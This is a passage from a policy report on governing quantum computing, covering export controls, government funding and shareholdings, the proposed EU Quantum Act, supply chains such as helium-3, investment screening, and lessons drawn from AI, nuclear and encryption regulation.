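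That approach works poorly for quantum computers. Data centres all over the world use American chips, and their owners need a steady supply of new ones, so Washington can attach conditions to each shipment. Most quantum computers stay with the company that built them. When a customer abroad uses a machine in New York, there is no shipment to attach conditions to. Officials could set conditions when a builder installs a machine in Germany or Japan, but the 2024 exception removes the licence requirement for countries with equivalent controls.

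The rule's use of "significant" for the volume of computing would not work well either. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips for weeks, so volume is a fair guide to risk there, but a quantum computer able to break an elliptic-curve key could do so in under half an hour. A quantum version of the rule would therefore need to apply to any use of a machine above a certain capability, which is another reason to define a higher threshold. The duty to investigate ownership would transfer easily, since it does not depend on the kind of hardware.

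The second precedent is an export-control order of June 2026, after which Anthropic suspended its top models. The order affected a service that customers use over the internet, so it is closer to the situation of quantum providers than a rule about chips. AI and quantum companies both run their systems centrally and can cut customers off within hours. Export law also covers software and know-how, and an AI model is software that someone could copy and send abroad. A customer who runs a program on a quantum computer receives only the results, so the legal basis for a similar order would be less certain.

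An order of that kind could also force a provider that cannot tell its foreign customers from its domestic ones to close its service to everybody, including the chemists it was built for. A provider that had already checked its customers could block only the accounts the order covered. Quantum providers could set up those checks now, while none of them has a machine that can break an encryption key.

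## Public money, ownership and supply chains

Export licences affect only the goods and know-how that leave a country. Governments have more influence over what companies build, because they pay for research, buy machines, own shares in the firms that make them, and keep out suppliers and investors they distrust. In the United States, the Commerce Department now does most of these things, sometimes several of them to the same firm.

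### Research money and private capital

American federal funding took its present form in 2018, when Congress passed the National Quantum Initiative Act. In November 2025 the Energy Department renewed its five quantum research centres with $625 million in funding. A 2025 strategy paper from the European Commission, the EU's executive, put public investment by the EU and its member states at more than €11 billion over five years, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026). A later Commission document gives a lower total, €8.6 billion, according to Stanciuc's *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (2026). Such totals combine programmes of different lengths, and some of the money has only been announced.

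| | EU | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the world's quantum companies | 32% | 25% | 5% |
| Share of quantum patents | 6% | 23% | 46% |
| Public funding announced | €8.6 billion | €5.3 billion | higher than the EU, no agreed figure |
| Private money raised by start-ups in 2025 | €1.1 billion | about €7 billion | – |

European governments have announced about 60% more public funding than the American government, but private investors have put more than six times as much into American start-ups as into European ones. Europe therefore has many small companies that struggle to grow. The patent shares are a weaker guide, because they give trivial and important filings equal weight.

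### What Executive Order 14413 asks for

On 22 June 2026, the same day he signed the order on encryption, President Trump signed Executive Order 14413, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. The order makes the federal government a customer as well as a funder, and starts an effort to build a quantum computer large enough for scientific discovery and to deliver at least one to an Energy Department site, where outside scientists could use it "to the extent possible". Officials and related documents have given 2028 as the goal, but the order sets no date for the machine. Its only 2028 deadline requires the Department of War to field at least three new quantum sensors by 30 September.

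The order's other deadlines run from the day of signing:

| Due | Main tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 21 August 2026 | choose the sensor projects; propose staffing for a larger counterintelligence team |
| 20 September 2026 | specify the research computer; report on supply chains; write a federal recruitment strategy |
| 20 October 2026 | plan how to encourage American component makers; submit five-year plans for sensors and networks |
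| 19 December 2026 | update the national strategy; explore the computer's cost and timing; set up a national centre to assess machines; report on work with allies |
| 18 January 2027 | propose new members for the national advisory committee |
| 22 June 2027 | report on what larger commercial machines mean for national security, and every year after that |

Three of these dates had passed by early December. For the tasks due by then, the order calls for only one public result, a summary of the computer's specifications, and it lets the Energy Department decide how much to release. The other results go to officials, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that an agency was late. The order also depends on money that Congress has yet to provide, which may matter more than any of the dates.

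The assessment centre could be the most useful part. DARPA already tests companies' plans, but a buyer also needs to know what a finished machine can do, which qubit counts do not show. The Energy Department will run the centre in consultation with the departments of War and Commerce. The centre will probably have to judge the research computer that the Energy Department wants to buy, so outsiders should be able to see its test methods.

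The order twice suggests advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product at a set price if anyone makes it. Donors used one in 2009 to get pneumonia vaccines to poor countries. For quantum computing, the Energy Department could name 20 molecules and promise $5 million for each one's ground-state energy, correct to within 1 kilocalorie per mole. It would pay nothing if no company succeeded and $100 million if one company supplied all 20.

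The value of such a promise depends on its wording. If the department had made one for FeMoco in 2025, Zhai's team could have claimed the money with an ordinary supercomputer, which would have helped chemists but not a programme meant to build quantum hardware. The order asks for a machine that goes "beyond current classical computer capabilities", so the department would have to keep revising its list of molecules as classical methods improve. It would also need some way to check an answer that no ordinary computer can reproduce.

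### The government as shareholder

The Commerce Department has also taken shares in quantum companies, using money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026) cites securities filings that describe awards of $100 million each to D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum. Each firm gave the department shares worth the full award when it signed, but about half the cash depends on reaching milestones.

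A venture capitalist who invests in stages normally receives shares in stages too. Here the government receives $100 million of shares for about $50 million of guaranteed cash. If a company misses its milestones, the government will have paid about half price, unless the contract requires the government to return some shares. Existing shareholders bear most of that risk. They may accept it because a federal award reassures other investors, and because a company that meets every milestone has in effect sold its shares at the market price on the day of signing.

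Supporters of such deals argue that taxpayers who carry the risk of an unproven technology should share in the gains, which a grant does not allow. The government had already applied this reasoning in August 2025, when it converted $8.9 billion of support for Intel into about a tenth of the company. In 2024 the Australian and Queensland governments also offered PsiQuantum, a Californian company, A$940 million in equity investment, grants and loans to build its first large machine in Brisbane.

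The American case is difficult because the Commerce Department also regulates these companies. Its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which quantum computers need an export licence, and NIST, another part of the department, sets technical standards. Two of the three firms are close to a regulatory boundary, since the export entry for complete computers leaves out D-Wave's annealers and misses Quantinuum's Helios by two qubits. Tightening the entry would probably reduce the value of the department's own shares, while leaving a gap open could lead competitors to suspect favouritism even if the technical reasons were sound.

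There is no public evidence that the shares have influenced a decision. The sums are small for a government, so money alone is a weak motive. Embarrassment may be a stronger one, since officials rarely like to see a company they chose fail because of a rule they wrote. The shares could also affect sales abroad. Quantinuum sells to governments and research institutes in Asia, and some of them may hesitate to run sensitive work on a machine from a company partly owned by the American government.

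Other governments reduce this conflict by separating ownership from regulation. In Britain, a specialist company, UK Government Investments, manages many of the state's shareholdings, while other bodies regulate the firms. The United States could move the quantum shares to the Treasury, give up any voting rights, and publish a date or price at which it will sell. It could also require the bureau to publish its technical reasons whenever it changes a threshold that affects a company the government partly owns.

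### What the EU Quantum Act would change

The European Commission proposed the Quantum Act on 25 November 2026. Its announcement, *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, lists three pillars: research, bringing quantum technology into use, and secure systems and supplies. National governments have mostly run separate programmes until now. France, for example, committed €500 million to its own companies.

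*Quantum act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (De Luca and Evroux, 2026), explains that before publishing its proposal, the Commission considered leaving the existing programmes alone or replacing them with a single EU framework with binding objectives. It chose a common framework, the Quantum Europe Framework Initiative. EuroHPC, the body that runs Europe's public supercomputers, would manage it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* (2026), the Commission and member states would coordinate their programmes through a new Quantum Strategy Board. An alliance would bring together companies and universities.

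The initiative would fund competitions on specific engineering problems, such as keeping a quantum computer reliable despite errors or navigating without satellites. Start-ups could get engineering help and training from a few innovation hubs, and every member state would have at least one acceleration centre. Companies with a product close to market could apply for "strategic project" status, which makes it easier to get EU money for production. The hubs and shared test sites may help small firms more than another research grant would. GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026) argues that a company often needs measurements from a facility its customer trusts before anyone will finance a production run.

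### Who could sell to European governments

The most disputed part of the Act concerns public purchasing. Stanciuc writes that public bodies could buy quantum technology only from EU-controlled companies, with an exception for EU-approved partners. A company would count as EU-controlled only if no government, company or citizen from outside the EU controls it, so the European subsidiary of an American group would not qualify. The rule would also apply to subcontractors, and the Commission could require certain critical parts to come only from EU-controlled suppliers.

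The EU's draft limits quantum tenders to "Union controlled entities" but also admits companies from countries that have joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. This wording comes from *EU reportedly shuts China out of quantum procurement*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that quotes the draft via Reuters. The agreement's members include the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not China or India. An EU official confirmed that companies from member countries would in principle be treated like European ones, but added that buyers could still restrict a particular tender on security grounds, according to *欧盟耍小心机* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

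In practice, the rule would mainly exclude China, while American firms could lose individual contracts that a buyer considers sensitive. How much they lose would depend on how often buyers use the security exception, which nobody can know in advance. GeekRadar reports that, according to the Commission, a single imported part alone would not disqualify a bid.

Chinese reactions to the exclusion varied. Huo Jianguo, of a Chinese society for the study of the World Trade Organization, told Global Times that it was outright discrimination and would hold back Europe's progress. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU accepted that Europe needs its own industry and secure supplies, but warned that closed blocs would make innovation more expensive. It also noted that the rule covers only specific public purchases. Guo Guoping, a quantum scientist and co-founder of the company Origin Quantum, expects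 Chinese firms to compete on price and quality anyway.

China's complaint would be stronger if its own market were open. It has been negotiating to join the procurement agreement since 2007, and since January 2026 its public buyers have given domestic products a 20% price advantage in many tenders. Still, the point about cost is fair, because European public buyers would have fewer bidders to choose from in a market that already has few.

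### The missing budget and the road to a law

The Act sets aside no money of its own. Future funding depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and needs the agreement of every member state. The Act would also allow the Commission to set up a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund with member states and the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, to buy shares in young companies.

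The €50 billion in many headlines about this plan, including Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026), is the size the Commission hopes the fund will reach. Quantum companies would share it with makers of chips, AI, biotechnology and security products. Le Monde Informatique's *Quantum Act* (2026) notes that there is no official amount, and the fund has not yet been created. If quantum companies received a tenth of the full €50 billion, which is only a guess, they would get €5 billion, several times what EU start-ups raised privately in 2025.

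The European Parliament and the Council of national ministers must now each take a position and agree on one text. The EU's Chips Act, which also combines subsidies with supply-chain rules, took about 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Quantum Act would apply from mid-2028, about a year and a half before 2030, the Commission's target year for Europe to become a world leader in quantum technology.

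*Quantum leaders back EU's Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that industry figures at the conference on 30 November welcomed the plan but worried about its limits. Cécile Perrault of QuIC, the industry consortium that wants faster export licences, called the proposal "great" but warned against restricting critical components. Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, said that several quantum materials are not produced in Europe and that Europe's borders are becoming "a bit too tight". The foundation has a direct interest, because it and Denmark's state investment fund are paying for a quantum computer from two American companies, Microsoft and Atom Computing.

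### China's state-centred programme

China relies less on start-ups, and much of its work takes place in state laboratories, above all at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. Private technology companies have withdrawn. Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in late 2023 and gave the equipment to a university, and Baidu handed over its own soon afterwards. State-owned companies have become more involved. China Telecom took control of QuantumCTek, a Hefei company that makes equipment for quantum key distribution and also sells computing hardware.

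Chinese officials do not publish a full quantum budget. A widely repeated estimate of $15 billion in public funding relies heavily on early reports about the Hefei laboratory, and researchers have never been able to confirm it. In March 2025 the government announced a venture fund that should attract about 1 trillion yuan (around $138 billion) over 20 years, but quantum companies will share it with AI, hydrogen and other industries. The EU's €50 billion figure is ambiguous in the same way.

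A state-run programme can pay for large projects with no early customers, such as the Beijing–Shanghai key distribution line. But if officials choose the wrong technology, few private investors remain to support an alternative. The published evidence is not enough to tell whether China gets more for its money than the United States.

### Screening investors

Foreign investment can also give a rival access to know-how. An investor with a seat on a company's board may see designs that export controls would bar the company from sending abroad. In the United States, a Treasury-led committee known as CFIUS can block foreign investments or attach conditions to them. A 2018 law extended its authority to small stakes that come with a board seat or access to technical secrets, if the company works on critical technology. Items on the export control list count as critical technology, so adding quantum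 items to the list in September 2024 also widened the committee's authority.

Since January 2025, the Treasury has forbidden Americans to invest in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers or make critical components for them, such as dilution refrigerators. The ban also covers Chinese companies developing some quantum sensors and networks with military or intelligence uses. The rules exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares, since a small shareholder gives a company little help beyond money. Congress put the programme into law in December 2025.

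Europe's screening of foreign investment is less uniform because national governments make the decisions. De Luca and Evroux note that the rules on foreign investment and export controls do not cover the same technologies. A country could therefore require a licence to export a refrigerator for quantum computers but have no power to review the sale of the company that makes it. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a revised regulation that would require every member state to screen foreign investments in sensitive fields, including quantum technology. The Commission has only asked member states to review the outbound investments their companies have made.

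Investment screening can delay a sale even when the buyer is from a close partner country. In May 2023 the Danish government blocked Hamamatsu, a Japanese manufacturer of light sensors, from buying NKT Photonics, a Danish company that makes lasers used in quantum laboratories. It approved the sale in 2024 after a second application, but the delay left NKT Photonics without a settled owner for about a year longer. A published list of trusted investor countries, like the tables for export licences, would help in such cases. Executive Order 14413 directs American officials to harmonise investment restrictions with allies, and a shared list would be a practical first step.

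### Guarding laboratories

Screening does not prevent theft or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. The FBI has a team that protects quantum research, and the June order requires the bureau to propose the staff needed to expand it. The team would warn companies and universities about threats, share information with them, and coordinate other agencies' contacts with them so that a small company does not receive conflicting advice.

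Advice of this kind is easy to give and fairly harmless, but investigations of researchers need more care. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese connections. Several of those cases collapsed, including one against an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the department ended the initiative in 2022. American quantum research relies heavily on foreign students, so a campaign that persuaded many of them to leave could damage the programme more than the thefts it prevented would have.

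### Refrigerators, helium-3 and lasers

Superconducting quantum computers need dilution refrigerators, which cool chips to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Bluefors in Finland is the best-known maker. Oxford Instruments in Britain, another leading maker, agreed in 2025 to sell its refrigerator business to an American company, Quantum Design. Maybell in Colorado and Zero Point Cryogenics in Canada are newer.

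A dilution refrigerator contains a mixture of two kinds of helium. Within about 0.87 degrees of absolute zero, the mixture separates into a layer of nearly pure helium-3 and a heavier layer that is mostly helium-4 but always holds at least 6% helium-3. Pumps keep drawing helium-3 out of the heavier layer, so more helium-3 atoms cross into it from the pure layer. Each crossing absorbs heat, much as evaporating sweat cools the skin. The refrigerator then recirculates the helium-3.

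Helium-3 is scarce because nearly all of it comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that some states make for nuclear weapons. About 5.5% of a stock of tritium decays each year, so a kilogram yields about 55 grams of helium-3, or roughly 400 litres of gas. That is enough for 20 new refrigerators if each takes 20 litres. A common estimate of American production is about 8,000 litres a year. Hospitals, physicists and border agencies with neutron detectors also want the gas.

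A rough calculation suggests that helium-3 supply could become a limit for machines with hundreds of thousands of superconducting qubits. Bluefors designed its largest refrigerators for about a thousand qubits each, so a machine with 500,000 qubits, the size in Google's estimate for breaking an elliptic-curve key, would need 500 of them. At 20 litres each, they would use 10,000 litres of helium-3, more than a year of American production, and large models probably take more. Each machine would need this supply only once, because the gas stays in a closed loop, but several companies might want such a machine at the same time.

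Buyers are already looking for other sources of helium-3. In 2025 Bluefors agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres a year, from 2028 to 2037, from Interlune, a start-up that hopes to mine it on the Moon. Nobody has mined the Moon before, so the deal is stronger evidence of demand than of future supply. Kiutra, in Germany, sells refrigerators that cool with magnets and need no helium-3, though for now they suit smaller jobs. Governments could also recover more helium-3 from the tritium in civilian reactors, as Canada can.

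Trapped-ion and neutral-atom computers need no helium-3, but they depend on lasers tuned very precisely to one kind of atom, and on fast cameras and light modulators to see and move the atoms. TOPTICA and Menlo Systems in Germany are important laser makers, and Hamamatsu supplies many of the cameras. A laser fault can stop a whole machine, and adapting a replacement from another manufacturer may take months.

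China also controls some inputs. The first cooling stage of many refrigerators uses alloys of rare-earth metals such as holmium and erbium, and China refines most of the world's supply. It announced export controls on both metals in October 2025 and suspended them the next month. For years Russia was a leading source of silicon enriched in the isotope that makes good qubits. The quantities needed are small, so stockpiles would be a cheap protection. The supply-chain reviews in the American order and the EU proposal should at least establish how many months' supply of each material companies hold.

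### Can buying at home work?

Three recent purchases and one stock market listing show how hard it is to apply a home-supplier rule in this field.

The Basque government in Spain paid for an IBM quantum computer that opened in San Sebastián in 2025. Under the EU draft, the government could probably buy from IBM again because the United States belongs to the procurement agreement, unless officials decided that the work was sensitive. The buyers of the Danish machine from Microsoft and Atom Computing are in a similar position. EuroHPC has bought mostly from European companies, including IQM in Finland and Pasqal in France. However, IQM's superconducting machines need refrigerators, which use helium-3 from outside the EU regardless of who makes them.

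Pasqal, a leading builder of neutral-atom computers, turned to American investors for growth money and listed on the Nasdaq in August 2026 after merging with an American investment vehicle. A month later, a French national defence programme excluded it. 凤凰网 quotes an EU official who blamed the move to New York largely on a lack of European growth capital. European savers send an estimated €300 billion a year out of the EU, so the money exists but too few investors are willing to put it into European companies.

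A strict ownership rule would punish such companies for solving a problem that Europe has not solved. The equity fund is supposed to solve it, but the purchasing rule could take effect first. The Commission could avoid this by delaying the ownership test until the fund is operating, or by judging control by voting rights and board seats instead of where the shares trade.

There is a good argument for favouring home suppliers for military work and for a limited number of first orders. A foreign government could order a company to stop maintaining a machine, and a military laboratory cannot wait for a replacement. Early public orders also help young companies survive until private customers appear. But applying the same rule to every university purchase would give scientists worse or more expensive machines. Applying it to components could hurt Europe's best refrigerator and laser makers if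 other governments copied it, because those companies sell to builders everywhere.

The American order has a similar problem with recruitment. It plans special pay, apprenticeships and training institutes for quantum workers and encourages researchers to move between friendly countries, but it contains nothing about visas. In September 2025 the same administration had put a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B visa, which technology firms use to hire foreign specialists. A start-up with ten employees can't easily pay that, and training an apprentice to replace an experienced physicist takes years.

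### Countries without a programme

Most countries have no national quantum programme. Their scientists can use quantum computers over the internet, usually on terms set by companies in a few rich countries. IBM's free plan has offered ten minutes of computing time a month, which is enough for teaching and small experiments but not for a chemist who one day needs a large machine for hours at a time.

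Quantum computing also threatens these countries, because their banks and ministries use the same vulnerable encryption as everyone else's. NIST's replacement methods are free to use, but finding and replacing old encryption takes specialists, who often leave for better-paid jobs abroad. A country that depends on remote access to quantum computers could also lose it overnight if a foreign government ordered the provider to cut off that country's users.

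The Open Quantum Institute, based at the physics laboratory CERN in Geneva, is the best-known attempt to share access to quantum computers. It began a three-year pilot in 2024 with money from the bank UBS. Teams from different countries propose problems in health, food or climate, and the institute helps them write quantum programs and find computer time. It has no large machine of its own, so it depends on time donated by partner companies. Within Europe, EuroHPC gives researchers from its participating countries time on its quantum computers, and the Quantum Act would add a common service platform for finding machines and simulators.

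De Luca and Evroux note that the OECD adopted a recommendation on quantum technologies in May 2026. OECD recommendations are not binding, and most countries without a quantum programme are not members. CERN is a more promising model. Its member states pay according to their income, share the equipment and publish the results. But agreeing on a new organisation of that kind takes years, and a machine that can also break codes would be much harder to share than a particle accelerator.

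Reserved time on national machines would be quicker to arrange. If the Energy Department set aside 5% of its research computer for scientists from countries without a programme, they would have 438 hours a year, worth about $3 million at the hourly price Koh's team assumed. On a machine as fast as the larger version in Google's chemistry estimate, they could calculate about 400 ground-state energies in that time. The customer checks providers need anyway would also cover these users, and the department could limit their calculations to listed molecules.

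## Lessons from AI, nuclear technology and earlier encryption controls

Migration deadlines, export licences and purchasing rules each deal with one part of the problem. Several organisations have proposed ways to govern quantum technology as a whole, and most of these proposals borrow from how governments handled an earlier technology. An earlier policy is a useful guide only where the two technologies share the features that made it work or fail.

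### Proposals for the whole field

The World Economic Forum's *Quantum Computing Governance Principles* (2022) draws on a year of interviews and workshops with scientists, companies and officials. It applies seven values, such as accountability and accessibility, to nine themes, including hardware, privacy and cybersecurity. Each theme has a goal, lists of opportunities and risks, principles, and suggested actions. On hardware, for example, the Forum expects only a handful of organisations to be able to build quantum computers, and warns that in a global conflict those organisations could deny access to everyone else. Its principle is that people should share access fairly, and the suggested actions include cloud access for the public and extra funding for poorer countries.

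These principles are voluntary and give little guidance when two of them conflict. The Forum wants many people to have access to the machines, but it also lists widespread access to codebreaking among the risks. It leaves governments the difficult task of writing rules on what people may use the machines for.

In an August 2025 article in *Science*, which LML, a Cambridge University law centre, summarises, Mateo Aboy, Urs Gasser, Glenn Cohen and Mauritz Kop propose that engineers first agree international technical standards, which would be more exact than principles and more flexible than law. Governments could later base regulation on these standards. In *Technology standards currently offer a greater chance of success than regulation* (2025), an interview with his university, TUM, Gasser says legislators should still draw red lines for high-risk uses once they can foresee those uses better.

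The main element is a quality management system like those medical device makers already use. An independent auditor certifies how a company works rather than each product. A quantum computing company might have to show who assesses the risks of a new service, who has the authority to stop it, and what records they keep. It could then redesign its machine every few months without applying for a new certificate each time.

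The international standards bodies ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on quantum technologies in early 2024, and Gasser argues that such committees let China, the United States and Europe cooperate where their politicians do not. *Scale Quantum, not bureaucracy*, which draws on a year of observing standards meetings and nine interviews, partly supports this and describes the meetings as a pressure valve for geopolitical tension. But it also found that starting while the technology is still uncertain makes it harder for institutions and governments to coordinate. Committees can probably agree on vocabulary, test methods and encryption now, because these are much the same for every kind of machine. Hardware standards are harder to agree on, because the six companies in DARPA's final stage are each developing a different kind of qubit. A certificate would also be poor evidence of safety, since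 a well-run company with perfect records could still own a machine that breaks encryption keys.

Kop, a lawyer who founded a Stanford centre for responsible quantum technology, has developed the idea further with Tracey Forrest of CIGI, a Canadian policy institute. In *A Strategic Framework for the European Quantum Act*, they wanted the EU to use the certificate as the basis for a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules, on high-risk quantum systems. The Act that the Commission eventually proposed consists mainly of funding, coordination and purchasing rules. Kop and Forrest (2026) also argued for coordination between governments in *Global Quantum Governance*, a brief from February. They looked for where existing rules would fail in imagined cases, such as a quantum medical scanner and a network of linked quantum computers.

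Kop has since turned this into a list of tasks for the G7. In June 2025 its leaders adopted a "common vision" for quantum technologies, but it had no deadlines and no way to check whether members acted on it. In *Why Quantum Governance Needs More Than a Common Vision at Évian*, Kop (2026) asked the leaders to have their existing working group deliver five things: a shared timetable for post-quantum migration, a review of weak points in supply chains, a plan for standards, guidance on export controls, and a report on market power. A named institution would be responsible for each by a set date, and the group would report back at the 2027 summit. None of this needs a treaty. The timetable would be the most useful of the five, because a bank that operates in several countries now faces several sets of dates.

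The OECD's recommendation of May 2026 resembles the Forum's principles, except that governments have agreed to it. Kop calls it the first intergovernmental standard in the field. The OECD describes its approach as anticipatory, meaning that governments prepare before a technology's effects are clear. The OECD's *Quantum Technologies as a New Paradigm for Digital Economies and Societies* advises governments to set up benchmarks that track what quantum computers can do, look for weak points in the supply of materials and components, and warn organisations now that their encryption needs replacing.

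Software companies prefer public funding to new rules. Their trade association, BSA (2026), recommends that governments fund quantum software, help industries adopt it, train workers, write a national strategy, cooperate with allies, and move to post-quantum encryption. None of these steps is a new regulation of quantum computers. The companies have an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, but they take security seriously enough to ask for the move to post-quantum encryption and for coordinated export controls. Business at OECD, a business group that advises the OECD, is also concerned about coordination. In its *OECD Landmark Recommendation on Quantum Technologies*, one of its officials warned that differing export controls and research restrictions could create unintended barriers.

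### The Collingridge dilemma

Most people who want rules soon rely on an argument about timing. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out that a new technology is easiest to change while few people depend on it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built factories, invested money and formed habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

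In 1985 few organisations used RSA public-key encryption, and replacing it would have cost little. But Peter Shor did not find the quantum attack on it until 1994, and replacing it now will take more than a decade and billions of dollars.

Atladóttir (2024), in *Navigating the Quantum Wave*, concludes that governments, which were late to act on AI, should act on quantum technology while it is young. Kop and Forrest describe a "quantum event horizon", a tipping point after which intervention becomes "exponentially more difficult". Officials cannot tell from this phrase how close that point is.

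For codebreaking, however, the dilemma is much weaker than usual. Specialists knew about the main harm before anyone had a useful machine, and the remedy, replacing the encryption, does not depend on how the machines develop. The dilemma applies in full to less certain matters, such as whether quantum sensors will make surveillance easier or whether a few cloud companies will control access to the machines. A detailed law on either of these today could easily address the wrong problem.

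Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology*, suggest ways to legislate under this kind of uncertainty. A law can expire unless legislators renew it, or start with a small change and leave room for adjustment. It also lasts longer if it protects a value instead of regulating one version of a technology. When nanoparticles turned out to behave differently from the same substance in bulk, some governments added particle size to the characteristics that make a chemical legally "new", so they did not need a separate law for nanomaterials. Similarly, a duty to protect medical records for as long as they are sensitive covers quantum attacks without mentioning them, while a rule that prescribed RSA would now be an obstacle to replacing it.

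### Six questions for four technologies

Marchant's team looked for lessons in biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. Other writers prefer lessons from nuclear weapons or the encryption disputes of the 1990s. The table compares quantum computing with the three technologies that offer the most useful lessons about codebreaking machines. In the last column, "harm" refers to governments' fear at the time that criminals and hostile states would hide their messages.

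| Question | Quantum computing | AI | Nuclear technology | Encryption software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do people know the main harm in advance? | Yes, for codebreaking | Only partly, as new abilities and misuses keep appearing | Yes | Yes |
| Does a defence exist? | Yes, if organisations install it in time | For some harms | Hardly any against a bomb, so states rely on deterrence | Partly, since police can seize devices or get data from companies |
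| Are the inputs scarce? | Some are, but they differ between types of machine | Advanced chips are | Yes, plutonium and highly enriched uranium | No |
| Can outsiders measure and verify capability? | They can confirm a high capability but not rule one out | Poorly | Yes, by measuring material | Key length yes, hidden weaknesses no |
| Can people copy it? | Circuits and designs yes, the machine no | Yes, a trained model is a file | Designs yes, material no | Yes, at almost no cost |
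| Who holds it? | A few companies and state laboratories | A few companies for the strongest models, anyone for published ones | States, nine of them with weapons | Everybody |

No other technology in the table matches quantum computing in every row. Quantum computing resembles nuclear technology in the first row, and its circuits resemble encryption software in the fifth. It is the only one of the four technologies whose main harm has a defence that organisations can install beforehand.

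AI differs from quantum computing most in the worries that drive its regulation. *Quantum Governance*, by Meneses and Myers, quotes the lawyer Eran Kahana, who argues that AI rules grew out of worries about individuals, such as unfair decisions and opaque reasoning. He expects quantum rules to grow out of fears about "cryptographic collapse, weapons proliferation, and systemic vulnerability". Builders of quantum computers also worry about scarce inputs such as refrigerators, helium-3 and lasers, and the OECD's *Mapping the Global Quantum Ecosystem* (2025) adds industrial diamonds, aluminium oxide and some metal salts to that list.

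### What the record on AI teaches

AI had many voluntary programmes before it had much binding law. Marchant and colleagues cite a count of more than 600 by the end of 2021. When NIST published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, Microsoft promised to follow it. IBM reviewed its own practices and concluded that they already matched the framework, which appears to have changed little there. Google worked on aligning its own framework with NIST's.

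Voluntary promises can be made faster than laws. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made safety commitments to the White House that would have taken Congress years to pass. Marchant's team, which includes a Quantinuum executive, thinks such measures prevented a good deal of harm, but concludes that they earn little public trust unless companies report what they have done. Quantum companies could agree on one set of principles, most obviously the OECD's, before there are 600 sets, and publish a short yearly report. A cloud provider could state how many large jobs it reviewed, how many customers it turned away and why.

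Limits based on capability have quickly become outdated in AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. When legislators agreed on that number in December 2023, only a couple of models were above it. By mid-2025 developers had trained more than 30, so the limit now covers models that have become ordinary. By a common estimate, better methods also cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, after three years a model as capable as one at the limit would need only about 4 × 10^23 calculations (10^25 ÷ 27), and the limit would miss it.

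Limits on qubits have the same weakness, since Google's estimate of the number needed to break an RSA-2048 key fell twentyfold in six years without any change in the assumed hardware. Kop (2026) argues that sudden gains can outpace rules written afterwards and that AI may speed up quantum engineering. Officials could define a limit as a fraction of the machine needed for the best published attack, say a tenth, and recalculate it every year. This would take more work than setting a fixed number, but the limit would keep up with improvements in published attacks.

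The AI Act is also the best evidence for the standards-first argument. The EU adopted it in 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Companies could not tell exactly how to comply because the technical standards were unfinished. Gasser had warned a year earlier that experts would have to develop them "feverishly". An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

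However, the Act's bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour, had applied since February 2025. A ban on a clearly defined act can work without technical standards, but a duty to make a system accurate or robust needs them. Legislators could now ban the use of quantum computers to break another person's encryption without authority, and hacking laws in many countries already cover much of this. Detailed duties for the companies that build the machines can wait until technical standards exist.

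AI models are also easier to copy than quantum computers. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief with an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second can copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. The developer can never get the copy back, and rules that bind the developer do not bind whoever has it. A thief who stole every drawing of a quantum computer would still have to build the refrigerators, chips and control systems and make them work together, which takes an experienced company years. Customer checks at the few companies that own quantum computers will therefore keep working for longer than similar checks on AI.

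People who cite AI as a reason for early binding rules have a good argument. Tech Policy Press' *Are We Ready for the Quantum Age* argues that waiting is justifiable only when the benefits are clear and the risks are low, ill-defined or little studied, and that quantum computing has many foreseeable dangers. This is right about codebreaking, for which governments have set binding deadlines well before any machine capable of it exists. For the vaguer dangers, the AI Act suggests that legislators who make rules early may later have to postpone them.

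Agreements between governments could also do more than this record suggests. The G7 Research Group treats the 2023 principles and code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima process as a precedent for quantum computing. G7 governments agreed on them within a year and could agree on a quantum code as quickly, but the code would need the reporting that most early AI promises lacked.

### Nuclear safeguards and the missing material

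*Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* (Kop, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, a treaty and an inspection agency modelled on the nuclear ones. Under the bargain struck in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire them, and all members kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

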